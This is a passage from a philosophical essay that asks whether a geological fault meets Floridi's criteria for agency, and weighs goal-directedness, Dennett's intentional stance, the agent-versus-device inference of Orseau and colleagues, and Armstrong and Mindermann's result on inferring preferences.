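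This does not come only from leaving out the loading. Helmstetter and Shaw simulated a block while holding the far end of its spring still, as if the plates had stopped moving. Depending on the initial stress and the stiffness of the spring, the block either slid more and more slowly or sped up until it produced an earthquake. They also point out that under this friction law an earthquake can come a very long time after the change in stress that triggered it. Even people who know how heavily a fault is loaded cannot tie its next slip to a particular push. SAN's *Scientists warned California’s biggest faults were under stress. Then the ground shook* covers a study that found the southern San Andreas and San Jacinto faults under their highest stress in at least 1,000 years. Asked when a major earthquake might follow, the director of the Statewide California Earthquake Center gave a range from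 today to 30 years from now.

Adaptability requires an *interaction* to change how the fault responds. If a fault does not slip under a wave in one decade but slips under the same wave nine decades later, its response may have changed only because time passed, which does not count as an interaction at this level. A test would need to compare two faults whose recorded histories differ only in an earlier exchange of waves. For example, it could use two copies of the fault with the 100-year cycle, assuming for simplicity that each slips as soon as its stress reaches a fixed limit. Weak waves briefly raise the stress by 0.1 MPa and strong waves by 0.6 MPa.

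| Year | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Large slip | Large slip |
| 85 | No waves arrive | Strong waves arrive, large slip |
| 98 | Weak waves arrive, large slip | Weak waves arrive, no slip |

In year 98 the first copy is two years' loading, or 0.06 MPa, short of its limit, so the weak waves are enough to set it off. The second copy was 0.45 MPa short in year 85, when the strong waves set it off. By year 98 it has regained only 0.39 MPa of the 3 MPa it lost. Its contacts are also younger, and the friction law makes them about 0.9 MPa weaker than contacts that have rested for 98 years, but that doesn't bring it close to slipping.

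Just before the weak waves arrive, both copies are still and have the same recorded state. They receive the same input, but only one slips. An observer with many such cases would conclude that strong shaking followed by a slip leaves a fault less responsive for decades. In Floridi's terms, an interaction has changed the rule by which the system changes state. The effect comes from two hidden quantities, the stress and the age of the contacts. *Spring-Slider and Finite Element Modeling of Microseismic Events and Fault Slip* (2020) describes the state variable in the friction law as capturing the history of sliding, much as Menace's beads capture its past games.

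A real fault would respond less neatly than the model fault. It might slip years after the waves, and a brief shake may affect it less than a lasting push of the same size. But adaptability requires only that an earlier interaction change how the fault responds, and the model fault meets that requirement. It is interactive, autonomous and adaptable at this level, so it is an agent at this level.

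### Seven earthquakes at Parkfield

The two copies are imaginary, and nobody can rerun a century to see what a real fault would have done without the strong waves. One of the best records of a real fault comes from Parkfield in central California, where a section of the San Andreas Fault has produced seven earthquakes of about magnitude 6 since 1857.

| Year of earthquake | Years since the previous one |
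|---|---|
| 1857 | |
| 1881 | 24 |
| 1901 | 20 |
| 1922 | 21 |
| 1934 | 12 |
| 1966 | 32 |
| 2004 | 38 |

The average interval is 24.5 years, but the longest is more than three times the shortest. In 1985 seismologists forecast the next earthquake for around 1988 and expected it before 1993, but it came in 2004. The sizes of the earthquakes make the uneven intervals harder to explain. If the plates loaded the fault by 3 centimetres a year, it would have stored 36 centimetres of slip before the 1934 earthquake and more than a metre before the 2004 earthquake, yet the two were about equally strong.

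A record like this supports the claim of autonomy, since an observer can't tell from dates and magnitudes why the fault slipped when it did. It is much weaker evidence of adaptability. The last two intervals are the two longest, but this is only a weak sign that the rule has changed, because six different intervals in random order would end with the two longest one time in fifteen. Someone who looked for patterns after seeing the dates could also easily find one as striking. By comparison, a run of twenty centre openings from Menace would be very unlikely to happen by chance. An observer also can't learn from the dates which waves had reached Parkfield or how the fault responded to each.

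The verdict that a fault is adaptable therefore comes mostly from experiments and models of friction. This is a weakness, but Floridi's verdict on Alice has it too, since it doesn't come from his thirty seconds of film either.

### A fixed law for the contacts

Now let the observer record the stress and *θ* as well. The first equation can be turned round to give the speed:

*V* = *V*₀ exp{[friction − *a*₀ − *b* ln(*V*₀*θ*/*D*)]/*a*}

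Here the friction is the recorded stress divided by the clamping stress. Once the observer has the speed *V*, the second equation gives the rate at which *θ* changes, and the stress changes at a rate of *k* times the difference between the loading speed and *V*. This calculation ignores the block's inertia, so it doesn't hold during the earthquake, when the observer has to include the block's mass. By repeating these steps, the observer can calculate each state of the fault from the one before.

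The same equations cover both copies of the fault. In year 98, one copy has high stress and 98-year-old contacts, while the other has low stress and 13-year-old contacts. Their responses differ because their states differ under a fixed law, so the fault is not adaptable by the standard that Floridi applies to Menace with its boxes open. It is still interactive, and it is still autonomous because its contacts keep ageing whether or not anything pushes on it.

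Seismologists have had a similar dispute, though it did not concern agency. After a large earthquake, a fault often goes on slipping slowly for years. This afterslip sometimes occurs on the same parts of a fault that produce earthquakes, which is puzzling if some parts can only creep and others can only break. One proposal was that the constants *a* and *b* vary over time, which would amount to a change of rule. Helmstetter and Shaw showed that fixed constants are enough, because the same patch can creep or break depending on its stress. They then fitted the full law to measurements of afterslip from the 1987 Superstition Hills earthquake in southern California. Many different values fitted, including some with *a* larger than *b* and some with *b* larger than *a*, so they could not tell from the measurements whether the fault was of the stable kind.

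A real fault has not been shown to follow a fixed law, though. Thomas and Bhat explain that neither of the two usual equations for *θ* reproduces all the laboratory results, and they criticise most current models for holding a fault's properties constant. Earthquakes fracture the surrounding rock, and the fractures change its stiffness and let fluids through, which affects later slip. Some of this damage then heals. If the damage alters *a*, *b* or *D*, an observer who records the stress and *θ* but not the damage will again see interactions changing the rule. If the observer recorded the damage as well, this too would be a change of state.

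### Three ways to keep the fault out

Floridi's table is based on thirty seconds of film, and a fault filmed for almost any thirty seconds would look like the rock in the table. But none of the criteria specifies a length of time, and he judges Menace on a whole tournament. If a fault takes a century to complete one cycle, a record of several centuries is equivalent to a rather short tournament. Requiring a human timescale would exclude faults, but it would make agency depend on how quickly a system does things, which neither Floridi nor anyone who adopts his criteria has suggested.

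Another objection is that somebody chose the level to produce the result. Whether such levels can be ruled out in general is a separate question. The objection is less plausible here than for the magnetic knife strip, because seismologists do record waves, and nobody can measure the average age of contacts that lie kilometres underground. If it is appropriate to describe a program without its code because a buyer has no access to the code, it is appropriate to describe a fault without *θ* for the same reason.

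Leaving out the loading is harder to defend, because satellites can measure it, but adding it changes little. The criterion of autonomy excludes only changes that are a *direct* response to an interaction, and the plates pull on the fault at the same rate on the day it slips as on the 36,000 days before. Similarly, nobody calls Alice's decisions direct responses to oxygen, though she takes it in all day.

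Records of past slips pose a bigger problem than satellite measurements for the claim that the fault changes its rule. Anyone with these records can work out how many years have passed since the last slip. If that number is included in the state, the two copies differ in year 98, and much of the apparent change of rule disappears without any underground measurements. But someone who knows which beads each of Menace's boxes started with and has a record of every game can likewise work out what the boxes contain now, and Menace's play then follows a fixed rule. Floridi treats the earlier games as experience that changed the rule, not as part of Menace's present state. It is hard to see why the fault's earlier earthquakes should be treated differently.

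The most natural reply is that adapting means learning, and a fault doesn't learn. Formosa and colleagues read the criterion this way: an adaptable agent modifies its behaviour through experience to refine its strategies and extend its capabilities, whereas inert systems follow predetermined chains of cause and effect. A fault has no strategies to refine, so it does not meet the criterion. This is probably what most people mean by "adaptable".

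The definition, however, requires only that interactions can change the transition rules. Floridi adds that adaptability "ensures" that an agent might be viewed as learning its own mode of operation from experience. But if adaptability ensures this, learning follows from a change of rule and is not a further condition. Anyone who accepts both the definition and the comment has to accept that a fault might be viewed as learning. Floridi's hospital agents do learn from their successes and failures, but he offers that as an example of adaptability, and the definition doesn't mention success.

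Someone could add a requirement that the new rule work better than the old one, but they would have to say what "better" means. For Menace it means losing fewer games, the standard the operator applies when adjusting the beads. A fault has no such operator, but faults do improve on some measures. Thomas and Bhat cite a study of 27 earthquakes that found more slip on mature faults, which past earthquakes have damaged more. If slipping a long way counted as success, faults would improve as they matured, which is absurd because nobody thinks that slipping a long way is a fault's goal. Excluding the fault on these grounds therefore requires knowing what a system's goals are, and Floridi deliberately left goals out of LoA2. He accepts that they could be added, but prefers to do without them so that the same description can cover groups and institutions.

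## The answer from goal-directed behaviour

An observer ought to be able to find out whether a geological fault has a goal. One influential proposal is to disturb the system and watch where it ends up. Suppose a driver meets a closed road and takes another, misses a turning and doubles back, and still arrives at the hospital. Someone following her from a helicopter could work out where she was going without knowing anything about her mind. On this view, agents differ from mere processes because their behaviour converges on an outcome despite disturbance, and an observer can see this in a record of inputs and outputs.

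### Purpose as the correction of error

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) is the classic statement of this answer. Pickering traces the paper, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

Their method ignores an object's internal organisation and considers only its output, meaning any change it produces in its surroundings, and its input, meaning any outside event that modifies it. Having an output is roughly all that LoA1 requires of an agent, so they start close to where Floridi does, but then divide behaviour into narrower and narrower classes.

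Behaviour is active when the object supplies the energy for its output, and passive when the energy comes from the immediate input, as when someone throws a stone. Energy that the object stored earlier counts as its own. An earthquake is therefore active behaviour if we count the bent rock around the fault as part of the object.

Active behaviour is purposeful when an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal here is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that "may interpret" is vague, but they think that voluntary movement makes the idea of purpose unavoidable. Someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses to bring it to her mouth, not which muscles to contract. They also argue that only some machines are purposeful. A clock runs in an orderly way but not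 towards any final condition, and a gun can be fired without a target, but a torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful in itself.

The torpedo has negative feedback, which means that it steers according to its remaining error. If the target is to the left, the torpedo turns left until the error is gone, and it turns again if the target moves. In positive feedback, as in some amplifiers, the returning output adds to the original signal and corrects nothing. The paper says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need negative feedback, but it also lists purposeful behaviour that has none. One example is a frog's strike at a fly, which is too fast for the frog to guide by sight. Presumably the frog needs signals from the fly before the strike but not during it.

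This account also explains why a machine that overcorrects misses its target, swinging from side to side in growing arcs. Patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain, make very similar movements when they lift a glass of water, and Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control this kind of feedback. They put behaviour that involves prediction in a further class. A cat runs towards where the mouse will be, whereas an amoeba only follows a source as it moves.

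Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected to most of these definitions. The paper he was criticising defines behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, so a still object counts as behaving when others move around it. This objection is minor, because behaviour is only the widest class and the later divisions can exclude the still object. His complaint that the paper never defines "correlation" is more serious. In the ordinary sense, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. A clockwork car that runs across a floor and stops against the skirting board has used its own stored energy to reach a definite position relative to another object, but nobody thinks it was looking for the skirting board. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless thing without tacitly bringing in human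 purposes.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950). They remarked that he seemed to object to almost everything in the original paper, and complained that he had offered no account of purpose himself. Taylor then supplied one that drew on beliefs and desires, but a critic can show that a definition lets in too much without offering another. The original paper already contained a better answer to cases like the clockwork car. If someone turns the car halfway across the floor, it carries on in the new direction, whereas a homing torpedo turns back towards its target.

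### The marble in the bowl

Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* lists many later attempts to explain goals in terms of how a system behaves, including G. Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) and Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961). Nagel's version uses two signs of goal-directed behaviour. Behaviour is plastic if the system can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting points. It is persistent if the system adjusts, within limits, to whatever might keep it from the goal.

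A standard example is the water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. If the animal drinks, its kidneys remove more water, and if it sweats, its muscles release more. An observer could discover this by measuring what goes in and what comes out. Nagel's later book *Teleology Revisited* makes the more general claim that people attribute goals to behaviour without being able to examine an internal program that controls it, and *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited and Other Essays* endorses this claim.

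A marble in a bowl passes both tests. It reaches the bottom from any side, and if someone flicks it away, it rolls back. A pendulum set swinging by a gust of wind also returns to rest. Nagel conceded that if such cases counted, nearly every process would be goal-directed and the term would be useless. According to *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, he argued against treating goals as unique to biology, partly because physicists can state classical mechanics in terms of goals.

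To exclude the marble, Nagel required the variables that control the behaviour to be independent, so that within certain limits the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others at that moment. When the marble is a small distance *x* from the bottom, the force pulling it back is about *mgx*/*r*, where *m* is its mass, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *r* the radius of the bowl's curve, so the distance fixes the force. By contrast, an animal can have too much water in its blood while its kidneys remove very little, as happens when kidneys fail.

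Nagel did not make it clear which variables had to be independent. Bedau tries six versions of the condition and rejects them all.

| What the condition requires | Bedau's objection |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables | Admits a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature |
| At least two independent restoring forces | Admits a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath |
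| Restoring forces that are independent but coordinated | Excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond to the blood separately |
| Disturbing forces that are independent of restoring forces | Excludes most systems with goals, because in them the two have to balance |
| The same, apart from any balance that the system itself brings about | Admits the marble, because smashing the bowl destroys the balance |
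| No simple, direct causal link between disturbance and correction | Admits a sufficiently elaborate contraption of pendulums |

The fifth version is Nagel's own reply to an earlier critic. He illustrated it with the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce the supply of steam. If someone unhitches the governor, any speed of the engine is compatible with any spread of the arms, so the link between them comes from how the parts fit together and not from a law of nature. Bedau answers that the marble's return also depends on how the parts fit together, since the marble no longer returns when the bowl is in pieces. Nagel could reply that the unhitched engine still has a speed and the arms still have a spread, so the two can vary separately, whereas a broken bowl leaves no restoring force.

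Bedau himself thinks the marble lacks a goal because its return to the bottom of the bowl benefits nobody. He imagines an animal whose organ of balance is a marble in a bowl. The marble moves exactly as before, but its settling at the bottom now benefits the animal, and the organ is part of a goal-directed system. If he is right, nobody could tell from the marble's movements alone whether it served a goal. His view is weakest for behaviour that has a clear target but benefits nobody. A homing torpedo fired by accident at an abandoned hulk corrects its course as well as any other. Bedau could say that torpedoes usually benefit the people who fire them, but then the goal would depend on the history of torpedoes in general and not on what this one is doing.

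### Target sets and basins

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) uses a similar idea to define optimisation, and the marble is an optimising system under its definition. An optimising system tends to move from any state in a large set (the basin of attraction) into a much smaller set (the target set), even if something disturbs it on the way. The definition applies to a whole system, such as builders together with their bricks, and does not require a separate part that does the optimising.

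Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with an estimate *x* and repeatedly replaces it with *x* − 0.001 × 4*x*(*x*² − 2). An estimate of 1 becomes 1.004 and gradually rises towards 1.414. If someone changes the estimate to 3 while the program is running, the next value is 2.916, and the estimate falls back towards 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. A negative first estimate can lead to −1.414, and with an estimate of 23 or more the values grow without limit, so Flint's claim that the first estimate can be any number isn't quite true of his code. These exceptions illustrate his remark that every basin has an edge.

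He goes on to classify a range of physical systems.

| System | Optimising? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Weakly | It rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley, but a barrier can stop it |
| The same, with a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom | More strongly | The robot can lift the ball over the barrier |
| Tree with soil and air | Yes | It grows to full size even after someone cuts it off at the base |
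| Moving billiard balls | No | If someone moves one, they come to rest in a different arrangement |
| Satellite in orbit | No | After a push it stays in its new orbit |
| Bottle of water with its cap on | No | The water stays inside, but water outside would not go back in |
| The universe | No, or extremely weakly | Almost all its possible states are already close to maximum disorder |

Some of these verdicts depend on which target set the observer has in mind. The billiard balls do not return to any particular arrangement, but they always stop. If the target set contains every state in which all the balls are still, the table reaches it however often someone interferes. Flint also gives two verdicts on the satellite, since he later mentions a satellite in orbit as an example of a system that loops through a series of states in its target set.

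He does not claim that every optimising system is an agent, and gives a tree as an example of one that isn't. He suggests that a system may be closer to agency if it has what he calls retargetability, meaning that a tiny change can give it a different target and leave it just as good at reaching the new one. Altering a few memory cells can make the robot move the ball to a different place, but no microscopic change will make a ball without a robot roll somewhere else. The tree comes in between, since growing leaves of a different shape would require the same genetic change in all its cells.

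### A fault that keeps up with the plates

The model fault with the 100-year cycle loses 3 megapascals of stress in each earthquake and regains 0.03 a year. If a neighbouring earthquake adds 1 megapascal early in the cycle, the fault reaches its limit and slips about 33 years sooner. If the neighbouring earthquake removes 1 megapascal, the fault slips about 33 years later. If the fault starts 10 megapascals below its limit, it takes about 333 years to reach it. In all these cases the stress ends up rising and falling through the same range. The behaviour is plastic and persistent, and in Flint's terms the range is a target set with a wide basin around it.

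The fault has something like the torpedo's error, which is the distance by which the rock beside it lags behind the plates. The lag increases the stress until the fault slips, and the slip removes the lag. After ten cycles the plates and the fault have both moved 30 metres. A creeping fault follows the plates more closely. If its friction rises with speed, extra stress makes it creep faster until the extra stress is gone, and then it slows to the plates' speed again. Following the plates in this way is a definite correlation in space with another object. Taylor restates negative feedback as the effects of an object's behaviour acting back on it to oppose what it is doing. A slip that uses up the stress driving it fits that description.

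It is still doubtful that the fault converges on a *target*. Calling the lag an error assumes that keeping up with the plates is the goal. An observer could equally say that the fault's goal is to stay locked, and that the plates prevent this for a few seconds every century. The same record fits both descriptions, which is a general problem with inferring goals from behaviour. The limited range of stress is also weaker evidence of a target than it appears in the model. Rock, like a rope, can bear only so much, so the stress on any fault has an upper limit. Below that limit, the stress on a real fault may not keep to a fixed range. At Parkfield, intervals of 12 and 38 years ended in earthquakes of about the same size, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed range.

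Nagel's independence condition does not settle the matter, because the fault passes most versions of it. Distance alone determines the restoring force on the marble, but how fast the two sides of a fault slip depends on the age of their contacts as well as the stress. With the values used earlier (*a* = 0.010 and *b* = 0.015), a fault whose contacts are 13 years old slips about 20 times as fast as one under the same stress whose contacts are 98 years old. The fault also passes the test of the unhitched governor, and in that respect it is more like the steam engine than the marble. In the model, if someone takes the spring off the block, the spring can have any stretch whatever the block's speed.

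A better reason for excluding the fault is that it has no separate source of energy for the correction. A torpedo uses its own power to turn in response to the sound of a ship, because the sound is far too faint to turn it. An animal's kidneys likewise run on energy from its food. But the stress itself drives the fault back towards lower stress, much as a marble's height above the bottom of the bowl brings it down. Requiring a separate source of energy would exclude both the fault and the marble, but it would not exclude everything without a goal. For example, Bedau's most elaborate pendulum has an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, and a candle flame, fuelled by wax, straightens up again after a draught bends it.

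Another test, based on Flint's barrier, is whether a system will move away from an end state temporarily in order to reach it. The robot lifts the ball away from the bottom because it can't get it there any other way. Similarly, a person will drive away from a hospital to reach the road that leads to it. A fault never takes on extra stress now in order to shed more later. Such a detour is good evidence of a goal, but many simpler systems that correct errors, including the amoeba following its source, would fail this test.

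Retargetability seems the most useful of these tests for telling Alice from the fault. A short phone call can send her to a different hospital, and she will deal with closed roads on the way there just as well as before. No comparably small change gives a fault a new range of stress that it returns to equally well. Pumping fluid into the rock can change the range, but only by altering the forces across a large area. An observer could establish all this from outside. However, the test separates Alice from earthquakes by a property she shares with a device as simple as a thermostat, which has a new target after a slight turn of its dial.

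One reviewer of Flint's essay thinks its definition should require learning. Without that requirement, the reviewer argues, the definition covers runaway global warming, which keeps raising the temperature. An agent, by contrast, can steer towards its target in many different worlds without first knowing which one it is in. Learning is a stricter requirement than Floridi's adaptability, because a change of rule counts as learning only if it helps the system reach its target. Nothing suggests that a fault's earthquakes make it any better at returning to its range.

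### Why Floridi leaves goals out

Floridi considers goals only when he answers the objection that machines have none, so a description that treats them as moral agents must have left something out. He replies that anyone could add goal-directed behaviour to LoA2, and people often do, because artificial agents can show such behaviour and even revise it. In his hospital example, both the human and the machine would meet this extra condition, so it would not help an observer tell them apart.

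This works as an answer to that objection. But Floridi introduced his three properties to distinguish a person from an earthquake, and for that purpose he needed properties that the human and the hospital machine share and the earthquake lacks. Goals don't separate people from machines, but neither do interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, so that is no reason to leave goals out of an account of agents.

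His other reason is that adding goals would overload the description and make it harder to understand "distributed morality", in which many small local actions combine into a large good or evil. This reason is stronger. Thousands of investors who each sell a few shares can ruin a company that none of them wanted to harm, and the crowd may have no target that it would return to after a disturbance. Businesses are less of a problem, since a company usually has aims, which its board can vote to change.

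Leaving goals out also has a drawback, because the three properties and the tests for goals exclude different things. Floridi says that the hospital thermostat is neither autonomous nor adaptable, although it corrects the temperature all day. A geological fault has all three properties when it is described by a seismologist's record of several centuries, but nobody can give it a new target with a small change. If LoA2 also required retargetability, it would exclude both the thermostat and the fault, and it would still include a learning thermostat, an email filter and Alice. The crowd in the falling market would no longer qualify, so Floridi would have to look for the moral agents among the individual investors.

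## The answers from prediction and from intervention

The same record of a fault's movements fits two claims, that the fault is trying to keep up with the plates and that it is trying to stay locked. An observer who can't choose between them could ask whether either claim helps predict what the fault will do next. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used this kind of predictive success as the test of whether something has goals, and computer scientists have since turned the test into formulas. Some of them think that successful prediction isn't enough. They say that agents, unlike other things, would have acted differently if their actions had had different consequences, and that the way to test for this is to change the consequences.

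### The lectern that wants to stay put

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three strategies for predicting behaviour. Someone who takes the physical stance uses a thing's materials and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the thing will do its job, and can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world, and what desires, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour people can reliably predict in this way really has beliefs and desires, and there is nothing more to having them.

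The strategy almost always works with people. Suppose an observer hears Mrs Gardner ask a caller on the telephone to pick up some wine on the way home, since he is coming within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner. The observer can predict that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one with a bottle. A physicist predicting the same thing from the motion of particles would have to follow every vehicle that the car might hit on the way.

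The strategy also has some success with things that nobody would expect to have beliefs. An electrician once gave Dennett the good advice to protect a water pump by offering lightning a better path to ground, explaining that lightning wants the best path but can be tricked into taking the second-best. But if a little success is enough, it is hard to see what the test excludes. We could correctly predict that a lectern will stay put by treating it as a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there.

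Dennett answers that attributing beliefs and desires to the lectern doesn't help us predict what it will do. We already knew that it would do nothing, and made up a belief and a desire to match. With people, animals and chess computers, this strategy is often the only practical way to predict what they will do.

One could reply that the difference lies in us. Robert Nozick imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict every movement on Wall Street from its particles. They would no more need the intentional stance to predict a stockbroker than an engineer needs it to predict a thermostat, so perhaps stockbrokers have beliefs only from the point of view of beings as limited as we are. Dennett thinks the Martians would miss something real. When a broker orders 500 shares, he could have placed the same order with countless other movements of his fingers and vocal cords, and the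 effect on the market would have been much the same. The Martians could predict the movements that occurred without noticing that the others were equivalent. People can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

A fault is much more like the lectern than the stockbroker. A forecaster who assumed that the fault wanted to keep up with the plates would predict a slip every day and almost always be wrong. One who assumed that it wanted to stay locked would nearly always be right, but so would someone who predicted that nothing would happen. To get the timing even roughly right, the forecaster would have to add that the fault puts off slipping until the stress overcomes the friction, which is the physical prediction plus a desire. Seismologists also predict earthquakes badly, but attributing desires to faults doesn't help them do better.

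### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this comparison into a calculation. The observer has a step-by-step record of a system's inputs and outputs and tries to explain it in two ways. A device description is a rule that uses the history so far to give the probability of each possible next output. An agent description starts from a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the system wants it, and assumes that the system usually chooses the output that serves this function best.

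There are many possible rules and many possible goals, so the observer averages over each, with more weight on those she finds more plausible beforehand. Let *M*<sub>d</sub> be the probability that the averaged rules give to the recorded outputs, given the inputs, and *M*<sub>g</sub> the probability that the averaged goals give to them. If she starts with no preference between agent and device, Bayes' rule gives

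*P*(agent | record) = *M*<sub>g</sub> / (*M*<sub>g</sub> + *M*<sub>d</sub>).

If she starts with a preference, she multiplies her initial odds by *M*<sub>g</sub>/*M*<sub>d</sub>.

Suppose a woman looking across a lake at dusk sees a dark shape, and drifting logs on this lake outnumber rowing boats by 1,000 to 1. A boat heading for the jetty would get closer to it in 80 per cent of minutes, and a log in 40 per cent. Each minute in which the shape gets closer to the jetty favours a boat by 2 to 1, and each minute in which it doesn't favours a log by 3 to 1. If it gets closer for ten minutes in a row, the odds of a boat rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and are now about even. After ten more such minutes, they are over 1,000 to 1 in favour of a boat. Her strong initial belief that nobody was steering delays this conclusion by only ten minutes, compared with starting at even odds.

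The method gives sensible answers in simple cases. Newton's laws explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, while a goal of reaching the ground explains at most why the stone falls. A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "heat when the room is too cold" is about as short as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature". AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program, contains a network that can choose good moves without looking ahead. Described as a rule, this network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but its goal, winning at go, is easy to state.

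Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons, in which the experimenter moved a triangle. The device rules depended only on what was in front of the triangle and which way it had last moved. With six kinds of square and four directions, there are 24 such situations and 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, fixed rules. Each agent's goal was to reach a particular one of the four balloons. The scores in the table are minus the natural logarithm of the probability, so a lower score means a better prediction. The odds are calculated from the difference between the scores.

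| Path of the triangle | Device score | Agent score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device, over 10 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent, about 940 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent, about 98,000 to 1 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device, over 10 million to 1 |
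| Heads for the magenta balloon, then for the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent, about 700 trillion to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, about 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route to the blue balloon is classified as an agent's because the balloon is hard to reach by accident. The random path shows that the calculation is limited by comparing only two explanations, since the better of the two can still be poor. An observer who gave each direction a one-in-four chance at every step would score 138.6 on that path, which is better than either model.

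The path on which the triangle changes balloons is more troubling. For that path, Orseau and colleagues used a model in which agents can change their goals. If an agent has to keep the same goal throughout, its score is 92.1, and the verdict on the same path becomes "device" by about a trillion to one. Even odds this large are only as reliable as the observer's assumptions about agents. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and call the result a subjective probability that includes the observer's biases and background knowledge.

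In later formal work, *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) replaces the comparison of predictions with a test of consistency. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of choice under incomplete information.) A system passes if someone can read its internal states as beliefs about hidden features of its surroundings and its outputs as the best choices given those beliefs and some goal. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) attribute states that combine something like belief with something like desire to random processes that have inputs and outputs. They also show how these states can update as inputs arrive, much as a rational person's beliefs do. Such work clarifies what it means to interpret a system as an agent. But consistency is easier to achieve than useful prediction, since even a lectern's behaviour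 is consistent with a desire to stay where it is.

### A goal for every rule

The method of Orseau and colleagues can be applied to the model fault with the 100-year cycle. Suppose the observer records each year whether the stress is below its limit or at it, and whether the fault holds or slips. In a thousand years, the fault holds in the 990 years when the stress is below the limit and slips in the ten years when it is at the limit. Their formulas then give these probabilities:

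| Description of the fault | Probability of the record |
|---|---|
| A device whose response to each level of stress the observer has to learn | 1 in 10,901 |
| An agent that wants to keep up with the plates | About 4 in 10²⁷ |
| An agent that wants to stay locked | About 4 in 10²⁷ |
| An agent that wants to slip when the stress is at its limit, and to hold otherwise | 1 in 1,001 |

A fault that wants to keep up with the plates makes 990 mistakes and ten good choices, while one that wants to stay locked makes ten mistakes and 990 good choices. The two score exactly the same because the observer doesn't know beforehand how often the agent errs. The device beats both by more than 10²² to 1, as we would want. But the fault with the peculiar desire in the last row never makes a mistake, and it beats the device by about 11 to 1.

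This desire only restates the fault's rule with "wants to" in front. The observer has to learn the device's response to each level of stress from the record, whereas the agent's goal already contains the right responses. We can construct such a goal for any behaviour by defining a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else. Every system maximises a function of this kind, so we can't tell whether a system is an agent just from the fact that it maximises something.

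One remedy is to give less weight to goals that take longer to state. "Win at go" is far shorter than a list of what to do in every position, but the peculiar goal attributed to the fault is no shorter than the rule that describes its behavior. Orseau and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for one version of their method, penalizing the length of a goal twice as heavily as the length of a rule, because otherwise everything might look like an agent.

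Allowing too many device rules causes the opposite problem. If a device rule can be any computer program, one such program simulates agents, so a device description of Alice need be longer than an agent description by at most the length of the simulator. The odds in favour of "agent" then can't exceed a limit that depends on this length, however long the record grows. Taking a program's running time into account weakens this effect.

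### Wanting to lose, or playing badly

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a preference for simplicity does not solve every problem with inferring goals. If a chess player loses every game, the same moves could come from someone who wants to win and is bad at chess or from someone who wants to lose and is very good at it.

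In their notation, *π* is a policy, the rule for what someone does in each situation. *R* is a reward function, which measures how much the person wants each outcome. A planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the policy looks for a pair (*p*, *R*) such that *p*(*R*) = *π*. Armstrong and Mindermann first prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is one line: let the planner produce *π* for every reward function. More observation won't help, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

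The natural preference for the simplest pair does not rule out three absurd ones. They are among the simplest by Armstrong and Mindermann's measure, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. In the first pair, the person wants nothing but follows *π* anyway. In the second, the person wants exactly to do what *π* prescribes in each situation, and always does what they most want at that moment. In the third, the person wants exactly not to do what *π* prescribes, and always does what they least want.

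A short program can compute the policy from any pair by applying the planner to the reward function, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Another short program can build each of the absurd pairs from the policy, so these pairs can't be much more complex than the policy. They are therefore about as simple as any pair can be. A similar argument shows that we can't even use simplicity to tell a person's goals from their opposites, because reversing both the reward function and the planner's treatment of it leaves the policy unchanged and adds only two minus signs.

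The pair that matches ordinary judgements about what a person wants and where they go wrong is probably more complex. It would have to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number changes the price someone will pay for chocolate, and why it changes the price they will pay for wine less. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but don't prove it, and all their results assume a reasonable programming language, since an odd enough language could make any chosen pair short. They conclude that we need assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone can't supply them.

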